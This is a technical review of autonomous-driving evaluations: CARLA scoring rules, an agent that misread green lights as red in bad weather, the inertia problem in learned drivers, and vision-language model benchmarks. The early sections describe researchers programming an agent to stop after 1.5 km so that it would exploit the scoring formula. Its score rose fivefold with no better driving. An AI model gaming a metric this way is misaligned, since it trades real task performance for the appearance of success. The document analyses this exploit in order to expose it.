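Stopping for good at a light can score better than running it only if most of the route is already complete. Let x be the share of the route completed at the signal, and let λ be the sum of the penalty coefficients for other infractions the car would commit over the whole route, assuming they are spread evenly. A car that stays stopped, without a timeout, scores 100x/(1 + λx). One that runs the red light and finishes scores 100/(1 + λ + 0.4). The second score is higher when 1.4x is less than 1, so when the car has completed less than 71% of its route. This threshold doesn't depend on the other infractions because λ cancels out of the comparison.

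These scores give developers a reason to make the car go when it cannot read a signal. Going loses no points if the light is green, and if it is red, one violation lowers the score less than stopping indefinitely would at most points on the route. This advantage disappears after enough violations. A car that runs six red lights and finishes scores 29.4, just above the stopped car's 28.6, but one that runs seven scores 26.3. The comparison also assumes that the stopped car would never start again. If it would read the next image correctly, waiting for that image would have almost no effect on the score.

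### Why driving further could lower the score

Version 2.0 sometimes gave a stopped car a better score than a moving one. Suppose a car completes 10% of its route and hits one pedestrian. If it stops there, its score is 10 × 0.5, or 5. If it drives on to 40% and hits three more pedestrians, its score falls to 40 × 0.5⁴, or 2.5.

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out when a car should stop to get the best score. Let I be the factor by which infractions reduce the score for each kilometre, L the length of the route in kilometres, and x the share completed. The expected score is then:

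score = 100 × x × I^(Lx)

Route completion rises steadily with distance, while the infraction multiplier is multiplied by I every kilometre. The score peaks at a distance of −1/ln I kilometres, or at the end of the route if that comes first. The team estimated I at 0.43 for its own agent, which puts the peak at 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of a 10.3-kilometre route. Finishing a route of that length gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907, which means infractions can reduce the score by no more than about 9% per kilometre.

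The team then programmed its agent to stop after 1.5 kilometres and tested it on the validation routes:

| Agent | Share of route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| Stops after 1.5 km | 11.5% | 5.10 |
| Drives on, trained without the validation town | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Stops after 1.5 km, trained without the validation town | 10.9% | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the first agent's score by more than five, although nothing about its driving had improved.

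The highest score that Zimmerlin and colleagues list for the secret test routes is 6.9, from an agent that completed 18.1% of its routes. Kyber-E2E, the 2023 entry that read green lights as red, scored 3.5 after completing 8.5%. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude from such low figures that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not they were designed to. An indefinite stop at a green light can have the same effect unintentionally. Under version 2.0, a false red about a kilometre into the route could protect an agent's score, and fixing its traffic light recognition could lower that score.

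Older Leaderboard results are poor evidence about indefinite stops. The blocking rule can end a route whether the agent set its speed to zero on purpose or waited at a misread light, and a low completion figure does not show which happened.

Scores also vary randomly. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw scores differ by more than 1 point between repeated submissions of identical agents, a large difference when the best score is 6.9.

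CARLA said it moved to version 2.1 because entrants had begun looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. Under the new formula, the score always rises with distance if infractions occur at a steady rate. The car that hits one pedestrian in every tenth of its route now scores 5 after 10% of the route, 8 after 40% and 9.1 at the end. The routes and scenarios stayed the same, but CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two versions.

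A car with many infractions still gains little from the later part of the route. In that example, the last 60% adds only 1.1 points. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed multiplying the share of the route completed by the penalty per kilometre instead. At a steady infraction rate, every further kilometre would then add the same number of points.

Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, mostly avoids this problem because its 220 routes are short, each about 150 metres long with one scenario. On a route that short, stopping early would raise the score under the old formula only if infractions cut the score by more than 99.8% per kilometre. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts only routes where the car gets the full score, so a car that never leaves a green light fails the route.

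### Scoring the decision to go or stop

None of these formulas checks whether a stop was correct. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, proposed a test that does. They build families of scenarios in which only one factor varies. Across one family, the gap between two parked cars narrows from 3.64 metres to nothing. The researchers measure each gap and label whether the car should drive through or stop.

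Bulat and colleagues then estimate each agent's *commitment*, how likely it is to try to get through, and its *competence*, how likely it is to succeed without touching anything. They plot both against the width of the gap and call the result a failure-boundary profile. Each curve's boundary is the width at which it crosses one half. TFv6's two boundaries were nearly equal, at 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it generally attempted the gaps it could pass. SimLingo attempted every gap, even the closed one, but usually passed without contact only when the gap was at least 3.38 metres wide.

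A summary measure, *decision accuracy*, combines the two kinds of correct decision:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed without contact + share of blocked cases in which the car stops)

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores 0.5 at most.

The driving score was a poor measure of whether an agent stopped when it should. At gaps too narrow to pass, SimLingo never stopped and averaged a driving score of 52.2, while the three agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also never stopped, but averaged only 36.1. Across the families that included cases where the car should stop, BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy, at 0.26. TFv6 had the highest decision accuracy of any learned agent, at 0.60, and a rule-based driver with privileged information reached 0.74.

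Some agents also stopped when they had room to go. In a family of scenarios with a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside, TFv6 did not proceed in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into its lane. Decision accuracy would count stopping with room to go as an error, and it should do the same for waiting at a green light.

In two of the seven driving families, the car turns left across oncoming traffic at a traffic light. The researchers vary the time between oncoming cars and label a gap as usable if it is long enough for the car to cross from rest with a safety margin. Neither family tests whether the car can read the light, and none of the seven varies the weather.

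At these junctions, the agents' errors were mostly going when they should have waited, rather than stopping indefinitely. Every agent went when the gap was usable. In the 29 cases where the gap was too short, TFv6 waited in 6, BridgeDrive in 3, the other learned agents in none, and the rule-based driver in 13.

The same method could test traffic light recognition. Researchers could vary the fog density at one junction, running each density once with a green light and once with a red one. They could label each case without measuring anything, because the simulator has the light's true colour. The commitment curve at green would show how dense the fog must be before the car fails to go, and the curve at red would show whether the car starts running the light as the fog thickens.

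The two curves would have to stay separate because opposite failures can produce the same decision accuracy. A car that reads every light as red would fail every green case and pass every red one, scoring 0.5. A car that drove through every light without hitting anything would also score 0.5. Bulat and colleagues had this problem with a warehouse robot. After they retrained its whole network, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50 because it went through every passable gap without contact, but it no longer stopped at any of the blocked ones.

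## The Kyber-E2E agent, which read green lights as red

Kyber-E2E, built by a team at the Chinese company Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, won the map track of the 2023 CARLA challenge, where each car receives a road map along with its sensor data. In *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, team members Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues report that their agent mistook green lights for red in harsh weather and stayed stopped until the scenario timed out.

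Kyber-E2E is a modular system, although "E2E" normally stands for end-to-end. The team could therefore replace the part that reads signals without changing the rest of the agent.

Kyber-E2E won with a score of only 3.11 out of 100, completing 5.3% of its routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues list 3.5 for the same agent, perhaps from another submission. More than 20 teams took part in the challenge, but only two made their map-track entries public, and the other entry scored 1.14.

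### How the agent read a signal

Kyber-E2E reads signals with a single forward-facing camera, in five steps:

1. The software cuts the image into regions where it expects to find signals and signs.
2. OWL-ViT, a network that finds objects from a written description, searches each region for a "traffic light", a "stop sign" or a "speed sign" and draws a box around what it finds.
3. The software calculates the direction and distance of each object from its box and the camera's known geometry.
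4. It crops the image to the box and passes the crop to ViLT, a network that answers written questions about images. The question is "What color is the traffic light?"
5. A set of rules compares the results with the map and corrects those that do not fit.

The team used both networks as released, without further training on CARLA images. Zhang and colleagues found that this performed well enough for their needs, and they had little time or data for anything else. Leaderboard 2.0 was new, and CARLA did not yet supply an expert driver whose runs could serve as training data. The team did record about 12 hours of driving in varied weather and light, but used it to train the detector for vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, so the network that read traffic lights had no training on CARLA's signals in rain or fog.

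ViLT also had no obvious way to report uncertainty. The question was about the light's colour, and Zhang and colleagues mention neither a confidence threshold nor an unknown state. This may explain why the agent read green lights as red. Fog and overexposure usually make a green lamp look grey or white, and a recogniser with an unknown state could report that no colour is visible. A network that has to name a colour may rely on a weaker cue, such as the unlit red lens above the lamp, or on the most common answer in its training data. The team did not test this explanation.

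The agent smooths its readings of other road users over time, and its planner ignores a newly detected vehicle until it has appeared in several successive readings. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a similar filter for the colour of a light, though one would not have helped with an error that repeats in every image.

The published planner also has no limit on how long the car waits. At each step it combines 11 paths with 12 rates of acceleration, scores the 132 possible movements, and picks the best. One part of the score favours brisk acceleration, so the car tends to move off unless something prevents it. A green light misread as red keeps it from moving, and in CARLA the error can last for the whole wait because the weather does not change while the car is stopped.

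### What changed when the agent received the true colours

To measure each part's contribution, Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of the agent with privileged information from the simulator and reran the validation routes. They also started with an agent that had perfect information and removed some of it. Timeouts, red-light violations and blocked routes are averages per route.

| Version of the agent | Driving score | Route completed | Scenario timeouts | Red lights run | Blocked |
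|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1.99 | 39.0% | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| As submitted, with true sign data | 6.17 | 30.7% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| As submitted, with the car's true position | 1.46 | 35.6% | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| As submitted, without map correction | 2.45 | 8.6% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fully privileged | 27.25 | 87.1% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Fully privileged, but sees objects only within 32 m | 7.76 | 76.2% | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

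"True sign data" means the real colour of each light and the real stop signs and speed limits. With it, the driving score tripled and timeouts fell from 1.22 per route to 0.50, slightly below the fully privileged agent's 0.56. Red-light violations fell by more than half, which suggests that the light reader had also mistaken some red lights for green or missed them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in timeouts to the light reader "identifying green lights as red light in harsh weather condition". The comparison fits that explanation, but with true sign data the car completed less of its routes than before and ended every one blocked.

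### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and colleagues report the false reds in a single sentence. They do not count the green lights the agent misread or separate the timeouts by weather or cause. "Harsh weather" could mean rain, fog or both. The evidence for the explanation therefore comes from the table, where the averages are based on small numbers.

Zhang and colleagues write that each figure is an average over 20 routes. If so, every average count would be a multiple of 0.05, but 1.22 is not. The figures for the submitted agent fit 18 routes, with 22 timeouts before the change and 9 after. The run with the 32-metre limit fits 17 routes. Some routes probably failed to finish for technical reasons, but the team does not mention this.

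The two versions also drove different distances. An agent that covers less of each route meets fewer lights and fewer staged scenarios, so it has fewer chances to time out. The validation routes average 12.39 kilometres, which allows a rough conversion to events per 10 kilometres driven:

| Events per 10 km | As submitted | With true sign data | Fully privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario timeouts | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
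| Red lights run | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 8.5 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The correction shrinks the drop in timeouts from 59% to about 48%. The agent with true sign data also no longer matches the fully privileged one, and times out about two and a half times as often per kilometre.

But the correction also helps check whether the light reader was at fault. If it was, better sign data should reduce timeouts and red-light violations, which should depend on reading signals, but have little effect on how often the car hits other vehicles or pedestrians. Timeouts and red-light violations both fell, and collision rates per kilometre hardly changed.

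The drop in timeouts could be due to chance. If timeouts occurred at random, and equally often per kilometre in both versions, a drop at least this large would occur about once in 15 attempts. The run with the car's true position shows how much results can vary. The light reader was unchanged, yet timeouts fell from 22 to 17 and red-light violations rose from 13 to 25. Knowing its own position better should not make a car run more red lights. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the simulator, which could also explain some of the improvement with true sign data.

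The higher driving score is even weaker evidence, because much of the gain came from driving less. Under the scoring factors of version 2.0, the drop in timeouts would multiply an average route's score by about 1.3. The drop in collisions would multiply it by about 1.8, but the car had fewer collisions mainly because it drove a shorter distance.

### Timeouts that had nothing to do with colour

A scenario timeout shows only that the car took too long. The fully privileged agent knew the colour of every light and still timed out about ten times in 18 routes.

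Limiting that agent's view had a larger effect. When it could detect other road users only within 32 metres, the range of Kyber-E2E's lidar detector, its timeouts rose from 0.56 to 1.41 per route. That is more than the submitted agent had, even though the agent with the limited view made no errors in reading lights. Its rate per 10 kilometres was 1.5, close to the 1.3 of the submitted agent with true sign data. The short detection range alone would therefore produce timeouts about as often as they occurred after the team corrected the light reader.

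Based on these figures, errors in reading signs and signals may account for roughly half of the submitted agent's timeouts, or a little over one every 10 kilometres. False reds are probably the largest share of these, but false readings of speed limits and stop signs could also have delayed the car.

The submitted agent had 22 timeouts but ended only 17 routes blocked, and a route can end blocked only once. Unless a single stop caused several timeouts, in at least five cases the car was slow, or it stopped and later moved again. A false red could still have caused some of these timeouts, if the agent read the light correctly before the blocking limit or the car crept forward.

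Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that could have settled much of this. They gave the fully privileged agent the camera-based sign reader in place of the true data. If false reds cause many timeouts, the agent should then have timed out much more often, especially since it drives more than twice as far as the submitted agent and meets more lights. But the published results for this run match those of another experiment in all 15 columns. In that experiment, the privileged agent had to estimate its own position. One of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.

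The difference matters because the duplicated row shows 0.61 timeouts per route, against 0.56 with perfect information, and no change in red-light violations. If the row belongs to the sign experiment, the camera-based reader did almost no harm in a car that otherwise had perfect information, which would count against the team's explanation. If it belongs to the position experiment, the result of the sign experiment is missing. Zhang and colleagues cite the row as evidence that the sign reader lowers performance, because the driving score fell from 27.25 to 24.69, but that drop is well within the variation between runs.

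### Why the car still got stuck

With true sign data, all 18 routes ended with the car blocked, up from 17. False reds may have ended some of the earlier routes, but without them the car just drove on until something else stopped it.

The most likely obstacle is a blocked lane. When a stationary vehicle or a construction site stands in its way, Kyber-E2E has to pull out into the neighbouring lane, which may carry oncoming traffic. Its rule for a safe gap is:

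gap = 40 m + 5 × speed of the oncoming vehicle + length of the obstacle

If the speed is in metres per second, an oncoming car at 10 metres per second and an obstacle 5 metres long require a gap of 95 metres. The car stays where it is if it cannot confirm that gap, and the lidar detector reaches a third of the distance. A radar detects more distant objects, but Zhang and colleagues write that the agent still lacks the long-range information it needs for this manoeuvre.

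From outside the car, this wait looks much like a stop at a misread light. In both cases the planner follows a sensible rule that requires information the sensors do not provide. Zhang and colleagues note that the planner became more dependent on accurate perception as they added rules, and that a perception error could stop the car.

### What the map could correct

The last step in the agent's perception compares detections with the map. When the team removed it, the car completed only 8.6% of each route instead of 39.0%, and every route ended blocked. No other change to the submitted agent reduced its progress nearly as much. (The driving score rose slightly, for the reason that affects all short runs under the old formula.)

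Zhang and colleagues say that the car often stopped because of false detections. The map rules apply to vehicles and other objects as well as to signals, so the experiment does not show how many of these stops involved traffic lights. Without the map, the car ran nine red lights in about 19 kilometres (4.7 per 10 kilometres), roughly three times the rate with the map, which hints that the map mattered for signals. The car may have missed lights, or obeyed lights meant for other lanes.

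A map of this kind can remove false detections in places with no signal, such as a shop sign or a brake light mistaken for a traffic light. It cannot correct the colour detected for a real signal, because it records the signal's location, not its current colour. The indefinite stops the team reported happened with the map correction switched on.

### CaRINA, which drives unless it sees red

CaRINA, the other public entry in the map track, handled traffic lights differently at almost every step. *Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning* (Rosero, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent, which a Brazilian research team built.

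CaRINA reads traffic lights with Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. The team trained it on 20,000 images from CARLA, recorded by day and night and in rain and fog, and labelled the traffic lights by hand. Red, yellow and green lights are separate classes, like "car" or "pedestrian", so the network finds a light and identifies its colour in one step. If a light does not look enough like any of the three, the network may not detect it.

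A stereo camera then gives the position of each light. The whole process is slow, handling at most five images a second, and Rosero and colleagues kept it only because lidar cannot detect the lights' colour.

The car's decisions come from a state machine, a small set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. It runs ten times a second and has four possible inputs:

| Input | What the car does |
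|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | Drives |
| An obstacle ahead | Follows it at a safe distance |
| A red light ahead | Stops |
| A stop sign ahead | Stops |

CaRINA's state depends only on its current input, so the car leaves the red-light state as soon as the input changes. The published rules include no timer for how long it has been in that state. If the detector reports a green light as red in every image, CaRINA will stay stopped, as Kyber-E2E did.

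The agent is less likely to stay stopped when its detector finds nothing. It has no input for a green light and drives whenever it detects no red light, stop sign or obstacle, so missing a green light in fog does not keep it stopped. The risk is that it also drives when it misses a red light.

CaRINA's results on the older Leaderboard 1 fit that weakness. Its route completion of 86% was the highest of any map-track agent, but its rate of red-light violations was 1.6, against 0.08 and 0.51 for the two agents ranked above it. Rosero and colleagues blame the violations on difficulty matching lights to the car's path and on lights that the cameras failed to detect. They also note that CaRINA uses the position of the light to decide where to stop, which may fail at junctions with an unfamiliar layout.

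CaRINA ran no red lights in the 2023 challenge, but it drove too little to show much about how it handles them. Its timeout rate was 2.10, against 0.54 for Kyber-E2E. Rosero and colleagues do not give the unit, but the figures are consistent with timeouts per kilometre, which would mean 16 timeouts in about 7.6 kilometres for CaRINA and six in about 11 kilometres for Kyber-E2E.

These timeouts are not evidence that CaRINA misread green lights. Its developers received only the final scores, with no record of individual traffic situations. In their own tests, the car got stuck behind stationary obstacles and was often too cautious to enter gaps in traffic. An agent can therefore have many timeouts without any reported problem with green lights.

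### Newer models and the question of colour

ViLT dates from 2021, and vision-language models have since become far more capable. Two benchmarks measure how well more recent models answer questions like Kyber-E2E's, although better models now exist than the ones tested.

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents VLADBench, a set of 12,000 questions about real road scenes. Of these, 795 concern traffic lights. They cover the type of light, its state (red, yellow, green or out of order) and the reading on its countdown timer. The researchers chose scenes in which the answer was not immediately obvious, and offered several similar answers to each question.

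| Model | Score on traffic lights |
|---|---|
| DriveLM (4 billion parameters, trained on driving questions) | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 74.5 |
| InternVL2 (4 billion), the model from which DriveLM was trained | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 62.8 |
| Dolphins (9 billion, trained on driving questions) | 42.9 |

A fifth of each score rewards the model for following the answer format. If both models always followed it, DriveLM answered about 69% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o about 60%. Some questions are about types and timers, which may be harder than colour, so these figures do not show how often the models misread colour. The scores also do not separate good weather from bad. Both figures are still low for a component that would have to read every light on a route.

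Training on driving data did not reliably improve scores. DriveLM scored almost six points higher than the general model it was built from, but Dolphins scored 15 points lower than its starting model, OpenFlamingo. Li and colleagues suggest that specialised training can damage abilities that the training data does not cover.

The models were worse at identifying which lane a signal governs. GPT-4o scored highest of the existing models, at 41, on the questions that link signs and lights to each other and to lanes. Giving the models the type and state of each light improved their answers about lights and lanes, but many were still wrong. A planner that relied on such a model could stop at a green light because the model read a neighbouring red light correctly but assigned it to the wrong lane.

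A correct reading also does not guarantee a correct decision. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 6,650 questions about what a scene contains and what the car should do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at identifying the state of a given object, with 74% accuracy, and GPT-4.1 was the best at choosing the car's action, with 57%. The benchmark gives no separate figure for traffic lights.

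Tang and colleagues also checked whether success on one kind of question correlated with success on another. Most correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In these models, better perception alone would not have produced much better driving decisions.

Another of their tests used 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. If a model gets 60% of single scenes right, and its errors are independent, it should get both scenes of a pair right 36% of the time. Nearly every model got fewer pairs right than this calculation would give, which suggests that the models often respond to a scene's general look and miss the detail that matters. A junction at green and the same junction at red differ by a few pixels, so models could confuse them in the same way, although Tang and colleagues did not build their pairs around traffic lights.

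The models were much better at judging the conditions. GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions about weather and lighting correctly. A system could use that ability to trust its colour readings less in fog or heavy rain, which Kyber-E2E could not do. The system would then need a way to get a better reading.

### A second look at the light

One way is to let the model get another image. DriveAgent-R1 (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is a 3-billion-parameter model that plans the next eight seconds of driving. When a scene is unclear, it can enlarge part of a high-resolution image, fetch the view from another camera, or retrieve an image from the previous five seconds.

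Access to these tools raised the accuracy of its first planned action from 45.3% to 51.3% on the team's own set of difficult scenes. The benefit depended on training, since a general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

The tools would help with some misread green lights but not others. Enlarging the image can make a distant lamp easier to read, but it cannot restore a colour that overexposure or a drop of water has removed. Another camera might show the colour if its lens is clear. Images from the past five seconds would be little help to a car that has been stopped for longer than that.

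Looking again can also cause a false stop. Zheng and colleagues write that a main limitation of the agent is that it relies too heavily on its latest tool output, and that it needs a better grasp of road layouts and traffic rules. Pedestrian signals could trigger this kind of error. When a car going straight has a green light, the signal for pedestrians crossing its path is normally red. An agent that enlarges this part of the image sees a clear red light, and if it gives the new image too much weight, it may stop even though it has read every colour correctly.

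To encourage caution, Zheng and colleagues give the agent partial credit in these tests when it chooses a slower action than the correct one. An agent that plans to stop when it should keep its speed still gets 0.2 of a point, and one that plans to slow down gets 0.5. An agent can therefore score well even if it sometimes brakes unnecessarily at green lights.

DriveAgent-R1 takes 6.7 seconds on average to produce a plan, and 7.9 seconds when it uses its tools. That is far too slow for a car approaching a junction at speed, but the delay would matter much less for a car already waiting at the line. A new reading every eight seconds could end a stop that Kyber-E2E could not end by repeating its question about the same camera view.

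## Learned driving agents that stay stopped

Kyber-E2E stayed stopped at green lights because it misread them. An end-to-end agent can also stay stopped at a green light that its camera records clearly, because it learned in training that a stationary car remains stationary. Most published tests do not distinguish between the two failures.

### The inertia problem

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this second failure the *inertia problem*. Behaviour cloning means training a network to copy a driver's recorded actions. At each moment, their network receives a camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left", and outputs the steering, accelerator and brake. It is trained to match the recorded driver's controls as closely as possible.

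The problem comes from the recordings, in which a stopped car usually stays stopped from one image to the next. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten images a second. The car is stationary in all 300 images, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last. A network that ignores the light and brakes whenever the car is stopped would match the driver in 299 of them. Learning to detect the green light would correct only the remaining image, so training does little to encourage it.

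Once the network controls a car, the shortcut sustains itself. After the car stops at a red light, the network does not accelerate because it has learned that zero speed predicts no acceleration, so the speed stays at zero. When the light turns green, the car stays stopped if its speed influences the network's output more than the light does.

Codevilla and colleagues treat this failure to restart as a case of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of on its cause. The recorded driver waited because the light was red, and the car's speed was low because the driver was waiting. But low speed predicts further waiting very well in the recordings, so a network can learn to stay stopped because the car is already stopped. A recognition error does not cause such a stop, so better weather or a cleaner lens may not end it.

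A modular system avoids this shortcut if its rule for pulling away depends on the signal's state, not the car's speed. But Codevilla and colleagues point out that its later stages cannot recover from a perception error.

Removing the speed input would also remove the shortcut, but the network needs to know the speed to learn when to accelerate or brake. The team kept the input and also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. Speeds are usually low at red lights and higher on clear roads, so this second task encourages the network to detect free space, curves and the colours of signals. The part that controls the car can then use the same information.

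On an older CARLA benchmark with light traffic, the second task raised the share of completed routes from 85% to 92% in the training conditions, and from 82% to 90% in a new town with new weather. Each figure comes from the best of five training runs. The figures cover routes left unfinished for any reason, so they do not measure how many stops at green lights the second task prevented.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well leading end-to-end models turn at junctions. One of the models, UniAD, has a component that processes the state of the car itself. On the turns in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, UniAD stalled in 11 of 24 episodes with this component on and almost never stalled with it off. The two results come from different sets of drives, but they are what we would expect from the inertia problem. In another simulator, UniAD scored lower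 with the component off (0.119) than with it on (0.213).

### Making a stopped agent creep forward

The usual remedy is a timer. If the car has not moved for a set time, ordinary code overrides the network and makes the car creep forward. The network then receives a speed above zero, which may be enough for it to keep driving.

A typical timer for a CARLA agent runs for about 55 seconds, then sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for a second or two. The distance the car moves depends on its acceleration, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) measured for several CARLA agents. Three of them took 0.9 seconds to cover the first metre from rest and 1.4 seconds to cover three metres. A creep of 1.5 seconds would therefore move the car a little over three metres, enough to take its front across the stop line.

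The timer has to wait longer than any red light lasts, or it will make the car run a real red light. This is fairly easy to arrange in CARLA. For example, if the four approaches to a junction take turns, each with 10 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 in which every signal is red, the full cycle takes 60 seconds. Each approach is red for 47 of those seconds, so a 55-second timer never runs out during a red light.

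The same setting would be dangerous on a real street. If cars arrive at random moments during a 90-second red light, 39% of them have more than 55 seconds left to wait, and the timer would send all of those cars over the line while the light is still red. For a 120-second red light, the share is 54%.

A longer wait makes creeping at red lights rarer but also keeps the car stopped longer at green ones, because the timer responds to elapsed time and not to the colour of the light. On the CARLA Leaderboard, the wait must also stay below 180 seconds, because a route ends once the car has been stopped for that long. Adding a check for obstacles directly ahead protects a pedestrian in front of the car but does little about fast traffic from the side.

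A timer also works better against inertia than against a false red. A car held by inertia may need only one push, but a car that misclassifies the green light as red will probably brake again a few metres further on, perhaps inside the junction. The new position may give its camera a better view of the lamp, or it may take the lamp out of view, in which case the car may drive on without ever recognising the light correctly. The car then finishes its route, and the only sign of a recognition fault in the results is a long wait.

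### TransFuser's timeouts in ANTI-CARLA

*ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches CARLA for conditions in which an agent fails. The program varies the cloud cover, rain, time of day and traffic, and runs the agent through scenes of 30 to 60 seconds. A scene counts as a failure if the car collides, commits another infraction or does not finish its route.

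The team ran two agents through the same 100 randomly chosen scenes in one town. Learning by Cheating (LBC), which drives from camera images, failed in 13 of them. TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar, failed in 23. TransFuser failed more often mainly because it timed out, but it had far fewer collisions and other infractions than LBC. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the expert driving TransFuser learned from may not have covered every kind of situation. The ten-failure gap could also be partly due to chance.

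In this test, a timeout means the car could not continue after a collision or its controller unexpectedly braked hard and stopped. TransFuser collided less often than LBC, so unexpected stops probably account for most of its extra timeouts. Some of these stops may have been at green lights, but timeouts include stops anywhere on the route, and the study does not report the colour of the signal at each stop.

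In bad weather, LBC had some of the highest infraction scores in the study. It tended to run into the vehicle ahead in heavy rain or unusual light, and it also did badly near traffic lights, tunnels and roundabouts. The study gives no breakdown of TransFuser's timeouts by weather, so it is not evidence that rain or darkness made TransFuser stop.

Both agents also had trouble detecting red lights. TransFuser's developers attributed this to signals on the far side of the junction, which are hard to see in camera images. In another town, where the program searched for difficult conditions, LBC ran a red light in 7 of 100 scenes and timed out in only 2.

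### LMDrive at a signal-controlled crossing

Li and colleagues tested four driving agents at traffic lights using CCTest, a method that creates situations close to the limit of what a car can handle and checks by calculation that a safe course of action exists. The agents were InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive, which uses a large language model to process its sensor data.

In the traffic light test, the car must cross a 20-metre junction. The signal starts green and turns yellow at the next simulation step. It stays yellow for three seconds, then all signals are red for two seconds before the side road gets a green light. A car that decides to go therefore has five seconds to clear the junction. A stationary vehicle stands beyond the junction, at distances from 0 to 520 metres. The car starts either at rest at the stop line or a short distance before it at 4 metres per second, and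 the team ran each case five times.

| Agent | Starting at rest | Starting at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Cleared the junction in time in all 65 runs with at least 40 m of room beyond it, and in none of the 10 with less | Cleared it in time in every run |
| MILE | Got stuck in all 5 runs with no room beyond the junction, and cleared it in time in 45 of the other 70 | Got stuck with no room beyond the junction, and otherwise cleared it in time |
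| TransFuser | Waited in every run | Stopped in every run |
| LMDrive | Got stuck in all 5 runs with no room beyond the junction, and was too slow in the other 70 | Turned right instead of going straight on in every run |

In its five blocked runs, LMDrive got stuck because of the other vehicle, not the colour of the light. The vehicle stood right at the exit, so LMDrive had no room to leave the junction after entering it.

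In the 70 slow runs, LMDrive must have set off late or driven more slowly than it could. It accelerates at the same rate as InterFuser and has a higher top speed (6.5 metres per second against 5). InterFuser cleared the junction whenever it had at least 40 metres of room, so LMDrive should have been able to do the same. A mild form of inertia would explain the slow runs, but so would hesitation at the yellow light.

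TransFuser never crossed, but waiting was the safe choice. Its top speed is 4 metres per second, so it needs five seconds to cover 20 metres, plus the time to accelerate. A test that only counted stops would have ranked it last.

None of these results isolates the effect of signal colour. The green light lasts only one step, so no car can wait through a normal green phase. The team varied speeds and distances but not rain, fog or darkness.

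Li and colleagues also found that three of the agents, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive, drove through red lights. The team notes that InterFuser and MILE may have done well simply because they ignore red lights. Mistaking a green light for red would never make such an agent stay stopped.

### Turns at a green light in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive comes closer to the needed test. Its short routes cover 44 kinds of traffic situation, with five routes for each. In one kind, the car turns at a junction with a green light, and in another it makes a similar turn at a junction with a red light.

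Papers that use Bench2Drive usually combine these turns with other junctions and stop signs in a single score for traffic signs, which does not show how often an agent failed to move at green. An agent could raise its score by handling stop signs better even if it got worse at green lights.

Even with separate results, five routes would be too few to measure an occasional failure. An agent that fails 45% of green-light turns would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Splitting the routes by weather would leave about one for each condition. A useful test of rain or fog would need to repeat the same junction many times, changing only the weather.

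### Current models run many red lights

The newest models seem to run red lights more often than they stall. Gao and colleagues examined this in Odyssey, a simulator with 100 city routes reconstructed from real recordings, using one run per model. The models ran between 32% (garage, 18 of 57) and 59% (AutoVLA, 32 of 54) of the red lights they met. The team's own model ran 27 of 64. The researchers left one model, Alpamayo 1.5, out of this check.

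The same study gives the share of turns on which each model stalled, in Odyssey and two other simulators:

| Model | Odyssey | AlpaSim | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoVLA | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| DrivoR | 1% | 13% | 1% |
| WA-JEPA | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1% | 16% | 30% |
| garage | 12% | 17% | 17% |

In Odyssey, no model stalled on more than 12% of turns, while every model in the red-light check ran at least 32% of the red lights. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts turns and the other counts red lights. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that treating a red light as green, which is more dangerous than stalling, is now also the larger problem for such models.

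These figures do not show why the models failed to stop. A model may have misclassified the red light as green, missed it, or detected it but given it too little weight. Gao and colleagues do not separate the red-light results by weather, so the results do not show whether rain or darkness contributed.

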